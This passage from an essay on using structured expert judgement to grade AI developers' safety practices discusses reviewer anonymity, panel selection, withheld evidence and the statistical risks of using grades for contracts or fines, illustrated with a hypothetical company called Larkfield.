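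If a body cited the task force's comparison in defence of IDEA, Larkfield's lawyers would quickly find that the comparison contradicts itself on whether IDEA records experts' reasons. It lists recording them as a strength of IDEA and failing to record them as a weakness. The IDEA guide does call for reasons.

Structured judgement has also won over some sceptical scientists. Cooke writes in Resources that for a long time scientists routinely used expert judgement but found it somewhat embarrassing and preferred not to discuss it. Climate researchers were suspicious of a 2013 study that used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Cooke credits the test questions with easing their suspicion, though he invented the test and so is not a neutral source. The ice-sheet panel was also estimating a quantity that will one day be measured, so the same defence would apply only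 to a safety panel's forecasts.

### Naming the reviewers

Scrutinizing a grade requires knowing who the experts are, but experts may need anonymity to score honestly. To meet both needs, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), written for the European Commission, recommends publishing the experts' names and employers, and separately publishing every answer under a number. The written reasons are also public. Only competent peer reviewers may see which person gave which answer.

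They give conflicts of interest, harassment and legal liability as reasons for keeping experts' names off their answers. Their example is a toxicologist at a drug company who, if his answers were to be published under his name, might say that anyone who wants the company's view should ask its president. Many people in AI safety are in a similar position, such as professors whose laboratories take money from developers or whose students go to work for them. If named, they might go easy on a funder, or grade a company more harshly than they believe is right because their colleagues dislike it. But anonymous reviewers don't risk their reputations by grading carelessly. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger among safety reviewers.

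Larkfield will want to know who gave the F. The convenor can refuse to say, but that leaves the complaint about hostility unresolved, because resolving it requires knowing, for example, whether that reviewer has campaigned against the company. An independent examiner could hold the key that links code names to people, compare the reviewers' declared interests and public statements with their grades, and report the result without names. If the convenor proposes three examiners and the company picks one, neither side controls the choice. The convenor should promise reviewers only that it won't publish the key, since a court could order it to hand the key over.

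### Objections that paperwork can't answer

Larkfield could also attack the whole exercise. Two rounds, code names and test results make a score of 1.14 look like a measurement, but it is partly based on opinions about how much safety is enough. Mills (2023) writes that when officials present a decision as science, people who disagree about the trade-offs can find their views rejected as unscientific or even anti-scientific. Jasanoff (2020) writes in *Judgment Under Siege* that governments' assessments of complex risks typically have no single correct outcome that everyone accepts.

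Specialists in elicitation concede part of this. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) defines a structured protocol as one that uses several experts, avoids unstructured round-table talk, and asks questions that observation could in principle answer. Observation can't settle whether Larkfield's exemption leaves enough protection, so by that definition a panel that decides this isn't following a structured protocol, however many rounds it holds. But a letter from seven professors who used no protocol also has false authority, and it makes it harder for readers to see which part is opinion.

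Hanea and colleagues also list many things that nobody has tested properly, such as how facilitators influence a group, how diverse a panel needs to be, and whether training removes biases. The convenor can therefore say that it followed a recognised procedure, but can't claim that every step makes the grade more accurate. Hanea and colleagues do think that calibration questions help an analyst "justify and defend" the final result, because the answers are the only way to choose between pooling rules based on quality.

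Even with a protocol, the convenor still chooses the questions and the people. Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide limits the convenor's control over the choice of people by asking each candidate to name other knowledgeable people, until no new names appear or the list is diverse enough. A small committee that includes at least one outsider then reviews the candidates. In a field where most people know one another, these nominations could produce a list of friends. Hanea and colleagues add that peers' recommendations don't correlate with the quality of someone's judgements about uncertain facts. They also advise that the analyst and the facilitator be neutral about the outcome. This is difficult for a body that campaigns on AI risk, so it should hire its facilitator from outside. It could also let companies object to a reviewer, with stated grounds, before scoring starts, because an objection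 is more credible then than after the company has received a D.

A protocol also can't supply evidence that the company withholds. Suppose Larkfield says its safety committee blocked two releases last year but won't show the minutes. If staff read them under a confidentiality agreement, the grade may become more accurate, but outsiders can no longer check how it was reached. If staff refuse those terms, the D may be right on the public record but wrong about the company's actual practices. The convenor should print "on evidence public by 3 June" next to the letter and let Larkfield decide whether keeping the minutes private is worth the lower grade.

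### Grades that decide fines or contracts

A company that gets a D in a published index can dispute it in a press release. If the same grade decided who could sell to a government, some companies would lose contracts because of the panel's margin of error.

Suppose a government buys only from companies with at least a C- (1.7). With the variances invented earlier, the average of seven reviewers has a standard error of 0.27. A company that would average 1.9 over many panels would score below 1.7 with about 23% of them. The government could instead exclude only companies that score below 1.26, so that a company whose true average is exactly 1.7 would be excluded one time in twenty. The 1.9 company would then almost never be excluded, but a company that would average 1.4 would pass about 70% of the time, up from 13% with the 1.7 cutoff. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, and a grading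 panel has no mandate to do that.

Regulators who rely on expert judgement have added further checks. NRC staff set out when a formal elicitation is warranted and which procedures are acceptable for results used to support a claim that an underground nuclear waste store meets the rules. They expected the judgements to supplement data, analysis and experiments. Later, the NRC wanted to use experts' estimates of how often large reactor pipes break as the technical basis for choosing the size of break to plan for. An NRC advisory subcommittee examined the draft report at a 2004 meeting where members of the public could ask to speak. *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (Brothers, 2005) gives an outside laboratory's assessment of the draft. An index whose grades had legal effect would need similar reviews, a deadline for appeals, and someone other than the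 convenor to hear them.

A legislature or an agency would also have to write down how much protection is enough, so that a company could read the standard before drafting its policy. The panel would no longer make value judgements, only forecasts, such as how likely the company is to keep a promise.

A regulator may also be able to demand documents that an index can't get. In their 1999 guide, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to prefer measurements to expert judgement where suitable ones exist, and to give their reasons when they set existing data aside. If a regulator could order Larkfield to hand over its safety committee's minutes but instead asked seven reviewers to infer what was in them, it would have to explain why.
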